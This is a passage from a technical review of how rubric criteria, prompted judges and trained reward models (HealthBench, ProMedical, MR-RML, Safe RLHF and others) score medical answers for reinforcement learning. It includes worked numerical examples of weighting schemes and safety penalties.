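This process produced 25,020 criteria from 2,082 dialogues, or about 12 per dialogue. The retrieved examples made the criteria more specific. When a single model worked without them, 1.29 per cent of the criteria compared were near-duplicates of criteria for other cases, against 0.08 per cent with retrieval. Wang and colleagues had a physician review 686 criteria from 60 cases. They chose cases on which several language-model judges had disagreed. The physician rated 90.7 per cent of the criteria as clinically meaningful.

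That is a good result for criteria no physician had edited, but it leaves about 64 that the physician did not consider meaningful. It also rests on one physician's judgement. Even if every criterion in a list is meaningful, the list can omit the most important one. For the chest-pain question, "uses calm language" and "asks about medicines" would both count as meaningful even if no criterion covered an ambulance.

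In some experiments, Wang and colleagues also removed criteria that the model being trained already met most of the time. The strictest version of this filter cut the 25,020 criteria to 10,055. Filtering saves computation, since criteria that every answer meets cannot separate good answers from bad ones. But if the filter removes a criterion for advising emergency care because the model already does so reliably, the reward no longer reinforces that behaviour as training continues.

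### Cost, coverage and weight

| Method | Who produces the criteria | What physicians or experts check | How a criterion counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Physicians, for each conversation | They write the criteria | Positive or negative points |
| ClinAlign, edited rubrics | GPT-5.1 drafts | Every rubric, by two physicians | Credit only, no points in the format |
| ClinAlign, principles | GPT-5.1, from 119 principles | The principles | Credit only, no points in the format |
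| ProMedical | Gemini 3 Pro drafts | Batches of 500 | Weights for essentials, bonuses and safety violations counted apart |
| Health-SCORE | A language model selects from 29 meta-rubrics | The groupings and the final list | +1 or −1 |
| InfiMed-ORBIT | DeepSeek-R1, from HealthBench examples | A sample of 60 cases, afterwards | −10 to 10 points |

Generating criteria takes little labour but some computation. Geng and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to compare how many tokens two methods need to build one rubric. InfiMed-ORBIT's method used about 5,400 tokens of input and 745 of output, since the input has to include all the retrieved examples. ProMedical's used about 1,400 tokens of input and 3,900 of output. They attribute the longer output to the criteria for proficiency and excellence, because the safety criteria take up only about 760 tokens.

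The cost of human labour is harder to compare. ClinAlign paid physicians $2.16 per question for editing and possibly for labelling, while ProMedical paid $4 for a half-hour check, or $8 an hour. ClinAlign's hourly rate was three times as high, but its physicians spent less than a fifth as long on each question, so its lower price per question mostly reflects faster work.

The choice of weights can change which answer scores higher. If every criterion in the original chest-pain rubric has the same weight, calling an ambulance counts as much as asking which medicines the man takes, and Answers A and B tie because each meets three of the four criteria. Health-SCORE's formula adds 1 for each positive criterion met, subtracts 1 for each mistake and divides by the number of criteria selected. Applied to all five criteria, it would give A 3/5 and B 2/5. That is the right order, but the gap is much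 smaller than under HealthBench's formula, which gives A 0.74 and B 0.30.

ProMedical's weights for essential criteria add up to 1, and most lie between 0.02 and 0.05. In the case of a suicidal medical student who fears that classmates will find out, the criterion about crisis helplines has a weight of 0.15. Geng and colleagues argue that small weights make the score stable, because one wrong verdict by the judge cannot change it much. But five minor criteria at 0.03 each together count as much as the helpline criterion, so meeting them can offset its omission.

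Coverage depends on the source material as well as the number of rubrics. Geng and colleagues criticise InfiMed-ORBIT for relying on a fixed collection from HealthBench, which may contain nothing close to a rare disease. Lyu and colleagues add that criteria derived from a benchmark can cause models to overfit to it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and suggest starting from clinical practice guidelines instead. One version of ProMedical already supplies guidelines and peer-reviewed literature to the model that drafts the rubrics.

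### When physicians disagree

Physicians often disagree about which answer is better. In ClinAlign, at least one of three physicians dissented on 44.8 per cent of the pairs, or about 3,150 questions. The overall kappa was 0.47, usually considered moderate agreement. In ProMedical, physicians who checked answers against finished rubrics reached a weighted kappa of 0.88. This might suggest that written criteria settle most of the disagreement.

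The two figures are not directly comparable, however. The questions and answers were different, ProMedical's physicians had far more time, and a weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. The figures also measure different things. Two physicians can agree that an answer tells the patient to go to hospital today but disagree about whether it should. A finished rubric already specifies whether it should, so high agreement in applying the rubric is little evidence that physicians would have chosen the same criteria or weights.

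Most of the disagreement disappears earlier, when the criteria are written. In ClinAlign, GPT-5.1 drafts a rubric to fit the answer that the majority preferred. A two-to-one vote leads to the same kind of rubric as a unanimous one, and the prompt doesn't include the dissenter's reasons. This is sensible if the dissenter misread the answer, but less so if the dissenter works in emergency medicine and saw a danger that two surgeons missed. In ProMedical's benchmark, a third, senior physician similarly decides when two reviewers disagree about a preference.

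An overall preference can retain more of this information. Training a Bradley-Terry model on all three votes would push the score difference for that pair toward ln 2, or about 0.69, which corresponds to a two-to-one split. Training on only the majority label pushes the difference as high as the other data allow. A rubric could also keep the dissent, for example by giving contested criteria less weight, but none of these four methods has a stated way of doing so.

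Conflicting guidelines cause a problem that more votes would not resolve. Suppose one national guideline recommends starting a screening test at 45, another recommends 50, and the user does not say where they live. A criterion that requires "45" penalises advice that is correct in the second country. Requiring both ages rewards a complete answer, but that answer may confuse a user who needs only one. Leaving out the starting age avoids the conflict, but then a wrong answer such as 70 loses no points. The best criterion probably requires the answer to ask where the user lives, or to say that recommendations differ and give the range.

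Criteria can acknowledge conflicting guidelines. InfiMed-ORBIT's instructions, for example, define accuracy as agreement with expert consensus but also call for acknowledgement of scientific uncertainty. But the writer has to notice the conflict first. A physician trained under one guideline may not know the other, and a language model may retrieve three similar cases that were all written by physicians who followed the same guideline. Adding guidelines to the prompt, as ProMedical's retrieval version does, helps when there is one authoritative recommendation, but when there are two, the result depends on which document the search returns.

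Reusing HealthBench spreads its physicians' choices to other rubrics. If those physicians settled a disputed point one way, Health-SCORE can generalise that choice and InfiMed-ORBIT can reproduce it in thousands of new rubrics. Agreement between the two on that point would then show only that they had the same source.

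## How criteria become scores: prompted judges and trained reward models

A rubric is a list of written criteria, but GRPO needs a numerical score for every answer the policy writes, which means applying the criteria many thousands of times during a training run. One option is to prompt a general language model to judge the answers while the policy trains. Another is to train a reward model beforehand to score them. The choice affects the cost of training and which scoring errors affect the policy.

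### Adding up separate verdicts

Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of using a prompted judge. In the first, which they call explicit aggregation, the judge checks the answer against one criterion at a time and gives a yes or no. The reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns, as in the chest-pain example. Each criterion is labeled essential (1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or pitfall (0.9), with the weights set by hand. For training, they word pitfalls positively, so that an answer earns credit by avoiding the mistake.

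One question in the medical dataset asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 50-year-old, 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula multiplies his base deficit (a measure of how much alkali he lacks, here 40) by his weight and by 0.3, which gives 780 milliequivalents. The reference answer recommends only about 150 in that time because rapid correction is risky.

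The table applies a slightly shortened version of their rubric to two invented answers. The full-dose answer gets the calculation right and recommends giving all 780. The cautious answer shows no calculation, recommends about 150, and explains that correcting everything at once would be dangerous.

| Criterion | Weight | Full-dose answer | Cautious answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 1.0 | yes | no |
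| Recommends about 150 in the first four hours | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Explains why only part of the amount is given | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Shows the steps to 780, then notes the lower dose | 0.7 | unclear | no |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Interprets the base deficit | 0.3 | yes | no |
| Mentions the risk of rapid overcorrection | 0.9 | no | yes |

The cautious answer scores 2.6 of 5.3 points, or 0.49. The full-dose answer's score depends on the fourth criterion, which has two requirements. A strict judge marks the criterion unmet because the lower dose is missing, for a score of 2.0/5.3, or 0.38. A lenient judge marks it met because the arithmetic is correct. This raises the score to 2.7/5.3, or 0.51, so the dangerous answer outscores the cautious one.

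Gunjal and colleagues themselves call fixed weighted sums brittle and hard to tune. But a weighted sum lets a person find the cause of a bad score. Anyone who reads the seven verdicts can see that the fourth criterion should be split in two.

Separate verdicts also take a lot of compute. The medical rubrics average 7.5 criteria and the policy generates 16 answers per question, so each question requires an average of 120 verdicts. One pass through the dataset's roughly 20,000 questions requires about 2.4 million verdicts, and the judge processes the question and answer again for each one. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, as the judge.

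A yes or no also doesn't show how sure the judge was. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) discusses an alternative called probability aggregation, which replaces the verdict with the judge's probability that the answer meets the criterion. If the judge gave the unclear criterion a probability of 0.4, the full-dose answer would score 2.28/5.3, or 0.43, and would stay behind the cautious one. But judges are usually confident, so most of their probabilities are close to 0 or 1, and the sum behaves much as it does with plain verdicts. To address this, the paper adapts the scale to the group of answers being compared, so that only differences beyond the group's typical high and low scores disappear.

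### One score for the whole rubric

In the second method, implicit aggregation, the judge reads the question, the answer and all the criteria with their labels, and returns a single rating from 1 to 10. The training code rescales this rating to between 0 and 1. Nobody has to choose numerical weights, and each question needs 16 calls to the judge instead of 120.

A judge that sees the entire rubric can give little credit for correct arithmetic in an answer that recommends a dangerous dose. It might give the full-dose answer a 2, or it might weight the arithmetic heavily and give it a 6, and the rating alone would not show why. Because the judge weighs the criteria internally, the weighting can change from one question to the next without anyone noticing.

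Whole-number ratings are also coarse. With 16 answers and ten possible ratings, some answers must tie, and if the judge gives every answer a 7, the question provides no training signal for GRPO. A sum of seven weighted verdicts can take many more values.

Gunjal and colleagues say the choice between a single rating and a weighted sum should depend on the application. The single rating gave them better results, but the weighted sum is easier to inspect.

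*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison, because it changed only the method of combining the verdicts. It trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with GRPO on the same medical criteria, word for word, in every run. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then graded the trained policies on HealthBench's physician-consensus criteria, which were not used in training. These criteria test whether an answer gets the main decision right for the user, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly.

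| Reward | Score on the held-out criteria |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of separate verdicts | 26.0 |
| One rating for the whole rubric | 36.7 |
| Groups of criteria that count only if all hold | 34.9 |

The single rating avoided nearly 40 per cent of the loss caused by the weighted sum, and requiring groups of criteria to be met together avoided about a third. The way verdicts are combined therefore matters, but a better formula did not make the training safe, because every reward left the policy well below its starting point on these criteria. The single rating's advantage was much smaller in science, at no more than 3.2 points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes this to long lists of demanding criteria, which overload a judge that has to consider them all at once.

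Rubrics help judges recognize the better answer. Gunjal and colleagues took HealthBench answers that practitioners had approved and made a worse version of each through controlled edits. Judges of different sizes rated both versions with and without the rubric. With the rubric, judges of every size more often gave the approved answer the higher rating, and the smallest judges improved the most. Rubrics that a language model wrote without seeing a reference answer helped less.

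This makes a small, cheap judge more attractive. But spotting deliberate damage is probably easier than the judge's task during training, which is to rank 16 answers from the same policy that may differ only in detail.

### A reward model that reads the criterion

ProMedical moves most of the judging to before the policy's training. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 labels pairs of answers criterion by criterion, and Geng and colleagues train an 8-billion-parameter reward model, ProMedical-RM, on these labels. ProMedical-RM then scores the policy's answers.

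ProMedical-RM uses a method called explicit criteria injection. An ordinary reward model scores an answer y to a question x as r(y | x), while ProMedical-RM also takes a criterion c as input and returns r(y | x, c).

Since each pair supplies one training example per criterion, the loss that Geng and colleagues minimise is the Bradley-Terry loss with the criterion added:

loss = −average of log sigmoid(r(winner | x, c) − r(loser | x, c)).

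In the prenatal screening case, Answer A explains the limits of the blood test, while Answer B is warmer but claims "15+ years" of experience. Suppose a partly trained reward model gives them the following invented scores.

| Criterion | Score of A | Score of B | Labelled winner | Winner minus loser | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains what the blood test cannot detect | 1.2 | 0.2 | A | 1.0 | 0.31 |
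| Offers emotional support | 0.4 | 0.9 | B | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Does not claim clinical experience | 0.1 | 0.8 | A | −0.7 | 1.10 |

The average loss is 0.63, and more than half of the total comes from the third row, where the model scores the wrong answer higher. Training corrects that row most strongly, raising A's score and lowering B's when the input contains the criterion about clinical experience. The second row still raises B's score relative to A's on emotional support.

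The separation is imperfect because the same parameters process every criterion, so a correction to one can affect the others. The formula also does not account for ties, such as when both answers meet a criterion.

Because the criterion is ordinary text, the reward model can apply rubrics that weren't in its training data. This is necessary in ProMedical, where the GRPO run uses 10,000 questions separate from those used to train the reward model.

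The project still relies on prompted judges even though it uses a trained reward model. GPT-4.1's labels matched those of human experts 93.2 per cent of the time. Geng and colleagues analysed the judge's mistakes before experts corrected them. About 64 per cent were false positives, which they define as acceptable answers that the judge marked as violations, and about 34 per cent were violations it missed. By that definition, most of the judge's errors were too strict, although Geng and colleagues conclude that it was too lenient.

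Some of those errors came from the wording of the criteria. Loose criteria about medical risk information accounted for about 23 per cent of all errors, and unclear standards for an answer's opening sentence accounted for another 19 per cent. A reward model trained on such labels also learns the errors in them.

Training ProMedical-RM took about 100 GPU hours on Nvidia A100 chips, compared with 450 for the policy. The trained model doesn't reduce the number of scores required. ProMedical uses groups of eight answers, so a rubric with 20 criteria would need 160 scores per question. But each score takes only one pass through a fairly small model, which doesn't have to generate a written verdict.

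### From scores to met or violated

ProMedical's final reward depends on a verdict for each criterion, because the proficiency score adds up the weights of the criteria an answer meets and the safety score counts violations. The reward model, however, returns a continuous score, and as in any Bradley-Terry model, only the differences between scores are meaningful. The zero point can shift with each criterion and question, so the boundary between "met" and "violated" may fall at different scores for different criteria.

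Geng and colleagues use calibrated thresholds to turn scores into states such as "adheres", "violation" and "veto". Calibrating the thresholds requires answers with known verdicts.

Suppose the system flags an answer for claiming clinical experience when its score is below 0.5. After training, A scores 0.9 and B scores −0.6, so the system correctly flags only B. In another pair, neither answer claims any experience, and they score 0.6 and 0.4, so the system wrongly flags the second. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would remove this false alarm, but the system would then miss a real violation that scores 0.35.

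The trade-off is between precision, the share of flagged violations that are real, and recall, the share of real violations that the system flags. On ProMedical-Bench, the project's own test set, ProMedical-RM reached 91.50 per cent precision and 86.80 per cent recall. GPT-5 reached 79.24 and 73.85 per cent, respectively. Qwen3-8B, the model ProMedical-RM was trained from, reached 66.40 and 63.80 per cent.

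ProMedical-RM misses about 13 of every 100 real violations. During training, a dangerous answer that the model misses keeps its full reward for quality. A false alarm punishes a good answer, which could teach the policy to avoid useful advice. The best threshold depends on how much worse a missed violation is than a false alarm, which is a medical judgement as much as a technical one.

### MR-RML and scores for whole dimensions

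Jin and colleagues also train a reward model in advance, but theirs scores broad dimensions of quality instead of individual criteria. They call their method multidimensional rubric-oriented reward model learning (MR-RML). They object to prompted judges because scoring answers during training is costly and depends heavily on the judge's consistency.

MR-RML starts with a three-way matrix of quality dimensions (such as the accuracy of information or the soundness of diagnostic reasoning), scenarios (such as emergency triage, follow-up after surgery and common childhood illnesses) and disciplines (such as pharmacy and paediatrics). For each combination, a language model writes questions that test the dimension in that setting. This covers combinations that are rare in ordinary question collections, though a generated question may be tidier than a worried parent's message.

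A language model also writes criteria for each question, including the one about the three-year-old who might take acetaminophen twice. The answers come in three grades:

- Poor answers contain deliberate faults, such as a wrong dose or a missing drug interaction.
- Medium answers come from a general medical model and may mention a risk without explaining it.
- Good answers come from a model that has authoritative guidelines to hand.

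A strong judge such as GPT-4 then rates every answer from 1 to 5 on each part of each dimension. For each dimension, the answer with the highest total becomes the good example, the one with the lowest becomes the poor example, and a random answer from between them becomes the medium example. The same answer can therefore be the good example for accuracy and the poor example for communication.

Jin and colleagues estimate that this saves more than 90 per cent of expert labour, because experts only define and check the standards. But the origin of the answers is a possible confounder. If the good answers often cite guidelines because the model that wrote them had guidelines in its prompt, the reward model could learn to reward citations instead of correct advice.

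The reward model converts the question and answer together into a vector (a list of numbers) and the description of a dimension into another. The second vector serves as an axis. The answer's score is its projection onto that axis, meaning how far it reaches in the axis's direction:

score = (answer vector · description vector) / length of the description vector.

In a simplified two-dimensional example, let the axis be (1, 0), the good answer (3, 1), the medium answer (2, 1.5) and the poor answer (1, 2). Their scores along the axis are 3, 2 and 1. The Bradley-Terry loss for each pair of neighbouring answers, whose scores differ by 1, is 0.313, so the two pairs contribute 0.627. Jin and colleagues also compare the good answer with the poor one, which adds 0.127.

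The projection ignores the second coordinate, so an answer at (3, 10) would also score 3. A ranking loss can also require better answers to lie closer to the axis. The three answers lie at distances of 1, 1.5 and 2. Each gap of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.474, for a total of 0.948. This is higher than the 0.627 along the axis because the gaps are half as wide, although the order of the answers is the same for both losses.

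Jin and colleagues add a geometric constraint meant to keep the medium answer's score between the other two. It is the square of the difference between the good-poor loss and the sum of the two neighbouring losses, here (0.127 − 0.627)², or 0.25. If the medium answer's score rose to 3, the same as the good answer's, the constraint would rise to 0.48, so it does favour a middle position.

They also expect the constraint to prevent exaggerated gaps between answers, but for correctly ordered answers the formula encourages wider gaps. The constraint falls as the gaps widen, reaching about 0.009 with scores of 9, 6 and 3. The ranking losses fall too, so no part of the formula limits the gaps.

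During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores each answer once per dimension, and the scores are added up. The question-specific criteria are no longer used at this stage, so the reward model's input contains only general descriptions. For the child with a cold, the input may mention drug interactions but not acetaminophen, so the reward model must already have learned that the cold medicine may contain it. Nobody needs to write a rubric for each new training question, but the rubric's specific medical knowledge no longer guides the score.

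The plain sum also lets a high communication score offset a low medication safety score. Jin and colleagues evaluate the finished policy on HealthBench but do not measure how accurately the reward model ranks answers, so it is hard to tell how much detail from the original criteria the reward model retained.

### How accurately ProMedical-RM scores answers

Geng and colleagues tested their reward model directly on ProMedical-Bench. In each of the benchmark's 5,505 single-criterion comparisons, a scorer is correct if it picks the answer labelled as better. For the overall figure, it must rank each question's two answers in the same order as ProMedical's rule, which puts safety first, then proficiency, then excellence. All figures are percentages.

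| Scorer | Proficiency | Excellence | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProMedical-RM, based on Qwen3-8B | 90.26 | 92.06 | 87.39 | 86.55 |
| ProMedical-RM, based on Llama-3-8B | 89.65 | 91.25 | 86.10 | 85.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.84 | 89.09 | 80.00 | 78.55 |
| GPT-5 | 92.06 | 91.94 | 77.39 | 76.42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.20 | 92.06 | 65.65 | 64.80 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 49.74 | 52.24 | 65.64 | 64.30 |

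Training on criteria raised Qwen3-8B's performance at judging proficiency from about chance level to nearly that of GPT-5. Results were similar with Llama-3-8B as the base model, which suggests that the improvement comes from the method rather than from something peculiar to Qwen3-8B.

ProMedical-RM's advantage over the large models comes almost entirely from safety. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, was among the best on proficiency and excellence but no better than the untrained Qwen3-8B on safety. A lack of medical knowledge is unlikely to explain the safety result. ProMedical's safety criteria include conventions, such as a ban on posing as a clinician, that a general model may interpret differently but that ProMedical-RM had learned from thousands of examples.

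The safety result rests on only 230 comparisons. ProMedical-RM was right on 201 of them and GPT-5 on 178. The 95 per cent margin of error is about 4 points for ProMedical-RM and about 5 for GPT-5. The 10-point difference between them is unlikely to be due to chance, but ProMedical-RM's 7-point lead over DeepSeek-R1 is much less certain. These estimates assume that the comparisons are independent, but several may come from the same question.

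The general models in the table date from 2025, so the results do not show how newer judges would do, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used in 2026. ProMedical-RM also had an advantage, because the same process produced the rubrics for its training data and for the benchmark. Licensed physicians checked the benchmark's answers against the rubrics, but Geng and colleagues also describe GPT-4.1 as the adjudicator for pairwise comparisons. GPT-4.1 labelled the training data too, so any of its biases that remained in the benchmark's labels would favour ProMedical-RM.

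ProMedical-RM's safety accuracy is given as 87.39 per cent in the main results but 77.39 per cent in an appendix, which describes it as comparable to GPT-5's. The higher figure is probably correct, since it also appears in the comparison of the two base models. If the lower figure were correct, ProMedical-RM would no longer have a lead over GPT-5.

The overall accuracy figures are also puzzling. Each figure in the table is within two points of the same scorer's safety accuracy, and Geng and colleagues explain that the safety rule caps overall accuracy. But for at least 565 of the 795 questions, the two answers do not differ on safety, so their ranking should depend on proficiency. False alarms could explain part of this, because a scorer that wrongly flags one of two safe answers will rank them by that flag, but they do not explain the untrained Qwen3-8B's overall accuracy of 64.30 per cent.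 A scorer that guesses on proficiency and is right about 66 per cent of the time on safety should reach roughly 55 per cent overall.

The gains over Qwen3-8B are about 22 points both overall and on safety. To within rounding, these match the 22.3 and 21.7 per cent gains that the paper's abstract attributes to a policy trained with GRPO, so the abstract's figures seem to describe an improvement in how answers are scored rather than in the answers themselves.

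Geng and colleagues found that training the reward model without the criteria lowered its pairwise accuracy from 88.50 to 83.15 per cent. When they kept the criteria but left out the safety examples, safety accuracy fell from 90.26 to 79.20 per cent. The direction of these changes is more trustworthy than their size, because the experiment's column headings do not match those of the main results, which list 90.26 as the figure for proficiency. The experiment supports the view that a reward model does not learn to detect safety violations simply by learning to recognise good medical answers.

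### The test on UltraMedical's data

A comparison on data from outside the project produced more modest results. Geng and colleagues used UltraMedical, an earlier public collection of medical questions with preferences between answers. They relabelled its preference data with rubrics from three methods and trained Qwen3-8B on each version. They also varied whether the model saw no rubric during training, the whole rubric at once, or one criterion at a time with a separate label for each.

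| Source of the rubrics | One criterion at a time | Whole rubric | No rubric in the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProMedical with retrieved guidelines | 84.28 | 83.20 | 81.60 |
| ProMedical | 83.60 | 82.32 | 81.94 |
| InfiMed-ORBIT | 81.63 | 81.07 | 80.85 |
| Gunjal and colleagues' method | 81.32 | 80.10 | 79.03 |
| Original UltraMedical labels | – | – | 80.53 |

Every method, including the two that Geng and colleagues did not design, did best with one criterion at a time. This is fairly good evidence for explicit criteria injection, although splitting the pairs also creates more training examples. The methods ranked in the same order in that column when Llama-3-8B replaced Qwen3-8B.

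However, the improvements are small. ProMedical's best version without retrieved guidelines scored about 3 points higher than a model trained on the original labels, and guidelines added less than another point. The 22-point gain on ProMedical-Bench is relative to a model with no reward training, while UltraMedical's baseline had already learned from medical preferences. The smaller gain is therefore the more realistic estimate of what adding criteria would bring to a team that already has a medical reward model.

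## Scoring safety apart from proficiency

Designers have to decide how much a safety violation counts against what the answer got right. They can subtract points for it from the same total, subtract more points than the rest of the answer can earn, void the score, or score violations separately and keep that score under a limit. This choice can reverse the ranking of two answers even when the verdicts on every criterion stay the same.

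### Four designs applied to one example

Suppose a patient who once had acute glaucoma writes that his eyes hurt, and the essential criteria for this question are worth 25 points. Answer A sends him to hospital but leaves out part of the explanation, so it earns 18. Answer B earns all 25 but also suggests using leftover atropine drops on the way, which the rubric lists as a 6-point violation. The penalty of 1.5 and the costs in the table are invented.

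| Design | Answer A | Answer B | Which does better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative points in one sum | 18/25 = 0.72 | (25 − 6)/25 = 0.76 | B |
| Penalty larger than any possible gain | 0.72 | 1.00 − 1.50 = −0.50 | A |
| Gate that voids the score | 0.72 | 0 | A |
| Separate cost under a limit | reward 0.72, cost −1 | reward 1.00, cost 3 | depends on the average cost |

HealthBench adds all the points into a single sum. B scores higher because it loses 6 points for recommending atropine, while A loses 7 for its gaps. A deduction of 8 would put A ahead, but B would still have 17 points and beat a safe answer with 16. B would score below every safe answer only if the deduction were more than 25. InfiMed-ORBIT's scale stops at −10, so if a rubric has more than 10 positive points, no single violation can put an answer that earns them all below every safe answer. The same deduction also lowers the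 score less on a longer rubric. With 50 positive points available, the atropine advice would lower the score by 0.12 instead of 0.24.

A penalty larger than any possible gain removes that dependence on rubric length. It also preserves the order among unsafe answers, so an answer with one violation still scores higher than one with two.

A gate multiplies the quality score by 1 if the answer is safe and by 0 if it is not. B then gets no credit for what it does well. But every unsafe answer scores 0, whether it contains one dangerous statement or five, and so does an empty answer. Training a policy on this score therefore doesn't favor an empty answer over one that recommends atropine.

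### A separate cost under a limit

The fourth design comes from constrained reinforcement learning. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trained a cost model alongside the reward model used in ordinary RLHF. Crowdworkers first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, and an answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then compared pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness comparisons trained the reward model, and the harmlessness comparisons and safety marks trained the cost model.

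The safety marks give the cost model something that an ordinary Bradley-Terry model lacks, which is a meaningful zero. Besides the usual loss for each pair, every single answer adds a loss of

−log sigmoid(s × cost), where s is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one.

If the cost model assigns a harmful answer a cost of 2, this loss is 0.13. If it assigns the same answer a cost of −1, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the cost up. Positive costs therefore come to mean "harmful" and negative ones "harmless". Zero has no such fixed meaning in ProMedical's reward model, so that model needs calibrated thresholds.

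Dai and colleagues first wrote down the goal they wanted: the highest possible average reward, with a cost of zero or less for every answer the policy might give. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee anything about every possible answer, they settled for a limit on the average cost. The training then maximises

average reward − price × average cost,

and adjusts the price as it goes. The price, known as a Lagrange multiplier, rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. Nobody has to guess in advance how many points a violation should cost.

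In the glaucoma example, A has a reward of 0.72 and a cost of −1, and B has a reward of 1.00 and a cost of 3. If the policy gives B a fraction q of the time, the average cost is 4q − 1, which is at or below zero when q is no more than 0.25. The average reward rises with q, so the best policy under this limit recommends atropine to one patient in four. The two answers score equally when the cost has a weight of 0.07, since 0.72 + 0.07 and 1.00 − 0.21 both equal 0.79.

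Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this problem safety compensation. In their example, one answer has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the policy meets the limit even though the second answer is unsafe. In one experiment, they started with a model whose average cost was already below the limit but whose answers were unsafe nearly half the time. Further training with the limit on average cost did not make it safer.

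To fix this, they replace each cost with max(cost, 0) before averaging. A then has a cost of 0 instead of −1 and cannot offset B, so the limit holds only if the policy never gives B. In the experiment, the number of unsafe answers fell. The change brings the method closer to applying a very large penalty, because in the formula any remaining violation raises the penalty weight and no safe answer can lower it again.

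Even a suitable average is only an estimate from a sample. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and requires the limit to hold with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model writes its answer, without changing the model's parameters. All of these guarantees concern the cost model's scores, so if the cost model doesn't penalise an answer that recommends atropine to a patient with glaucoma, a limit on those scores will not protect the patient.

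Dai and colleagues tested Safe RLHF on a general 7-billion-parameter model, and human evaluators found the model more helpful and less harmful after three rounds. The prompts included attempts to elicit harmful answers, and the paper's example is a user who asks how to become a serial killer. Refusing is the safest way to answer that question, but it is rarely the safest way to answer a patient.

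A medical system from Alibaba, described in *Quark Medical Alignment* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), also adjusts the balance during training. It keeps separate reward signals for correctness and usefulness, expert knowledge, user feedback and formatting. It puts the signals on a common scale, using statistics that stay fixed during training, and combines them into a single reward for GRPO. The weights depend on how difficult the task is, how much risk the answer carries and how far the signals repeat one another. Xu and colleagues argue that fixed weights let one signal dominate the others. Their weighting gives safety more weight where the risk is high, but it is a softer protection than a veto because the weights at that moment determine whether a violation outweighs good quality.

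### ProMedical's three scores

ProMedical uses the large penalty. Geng and colleagues give every answer three scores:

- **S1, proficiency**, is the weighted share of the essential criteria that the answer meets. The weights add up to 1.
- **S2, excellence**, is the number of bonus criteria that it meets, for qualities such as empathy.
- **S3, safety**, is the number of veto criteria that it violates, so lower is better.

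Two answers are compared on S3 first, and the one with fewer violations wins, whatever the other scores are. If S3 is equal, the answer with the higher S1 wins, and S2 matters only if S1 is also equal. This is a lexicographic order, like the order of words in a dictionary.

GRPO needs a single number, however, so Geng and colleagues combine the three scores into

reward = clip(S1 + a × S2, 0, 1 + b) − L × S3.

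Here a is the value of one bonus and is less than 1. The clip function keeps the quality part between 0 and 1 + b, where the margin b is above zero so that an answer with perfect proficiency can still gain from a bonus. L, the penalty for each violation, must be at least 1 + b.

It takes only a few lines to show that one violation outweighs any gain in quality. Let answer X commit k violations and answer Y at least one more. The quality part of X is no lower than 0, and that of Y is no higher than 1 + b. Therefore

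reward of X ≥ −L × k,

reward of Y ≤ (1 + b) − L × (k + 1),

and subtracting the second line from the first gives

reward of X − reward of Y ≥ L − (1 + b).

If L is greater than 1 + b, the difference is positive, so X always scores higher. If L is exactly 1 + b, which the paper's condition allows, the two can tie. With b at 0.2 and L at 1.2, an empty but harmless answer scores 0, and so does an answer with perfect quality and one violation. Geng and colleagues say that a single violation "strictly dominates" any gain, which requires L to be greater than 1 + b.

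The proof covers only the violations that the system counts, and ProMedical's reward model misses some.

### Proficiency does not stay above excellence

The reward preserves the first step of the lexicographic order but not the second. For example, suppose a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, and one safe answer has a proficiency of 0.90 and no bonuses, while another has a proficiency of 0.80 and two bonuses. The ranking rule puts the first answer ahead for its higher proficiency, but the reward puts the second ahead, with 0.80 + 0.20 = 1.00 against 0.90.

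The size of the problem depends on a, the value of each bonus. A bonus worth 0.1 can make up for missing two to five typical essential criteria. In the case of the suicidal medical student, two such bonuses would more than cover the 0.15 lost by leaving out the crisis helpline. To keep proficiency first, all the bonuses together would have to be worth less than the smallest possible difference in S1. If that difference were 0.02 and there were four bonuses, a would have to be below 0.005, and bonuses that small would hardly affect training.

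One could reasonably prefer the reward to the ranking rule here. Under the rule's strict order, a kind answer with a proficiency of 0.89 ranks below a cold one with 0.90, and few physicians would insist on that. But the reward and the rule then rank some answers differently, and only the reward is used to train the policy.

The paper's case studies give further versions of the scoring rule. In the prenatal screening case, a safe answer beats an unsafe one, and if both are safe or both are unsafe, the answer with the higher S1 + S2 wins. That sum has no factor a, so one bonus counts as much as meeting every essential criterion. An answer with a proficiency of 0.2 and one bonus would score 1.2 and beat a perfectly proficient answer with no bonus. If both answers have violations, the number of violations no longer matters. The text of the same case also describes the veto as nullifying the score,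 which is a gate.

The fertility case sets the penalty at minus infinity, which would break GRPO because the average of any group containing that reward would also be minus infinity and the advantages would be undefined. Geng and colleagues give the formula with the finite penalty for their GRPO run, and the case studies are probably loose illustrations of it. A team that copied the rule from a case study would still get a different system.

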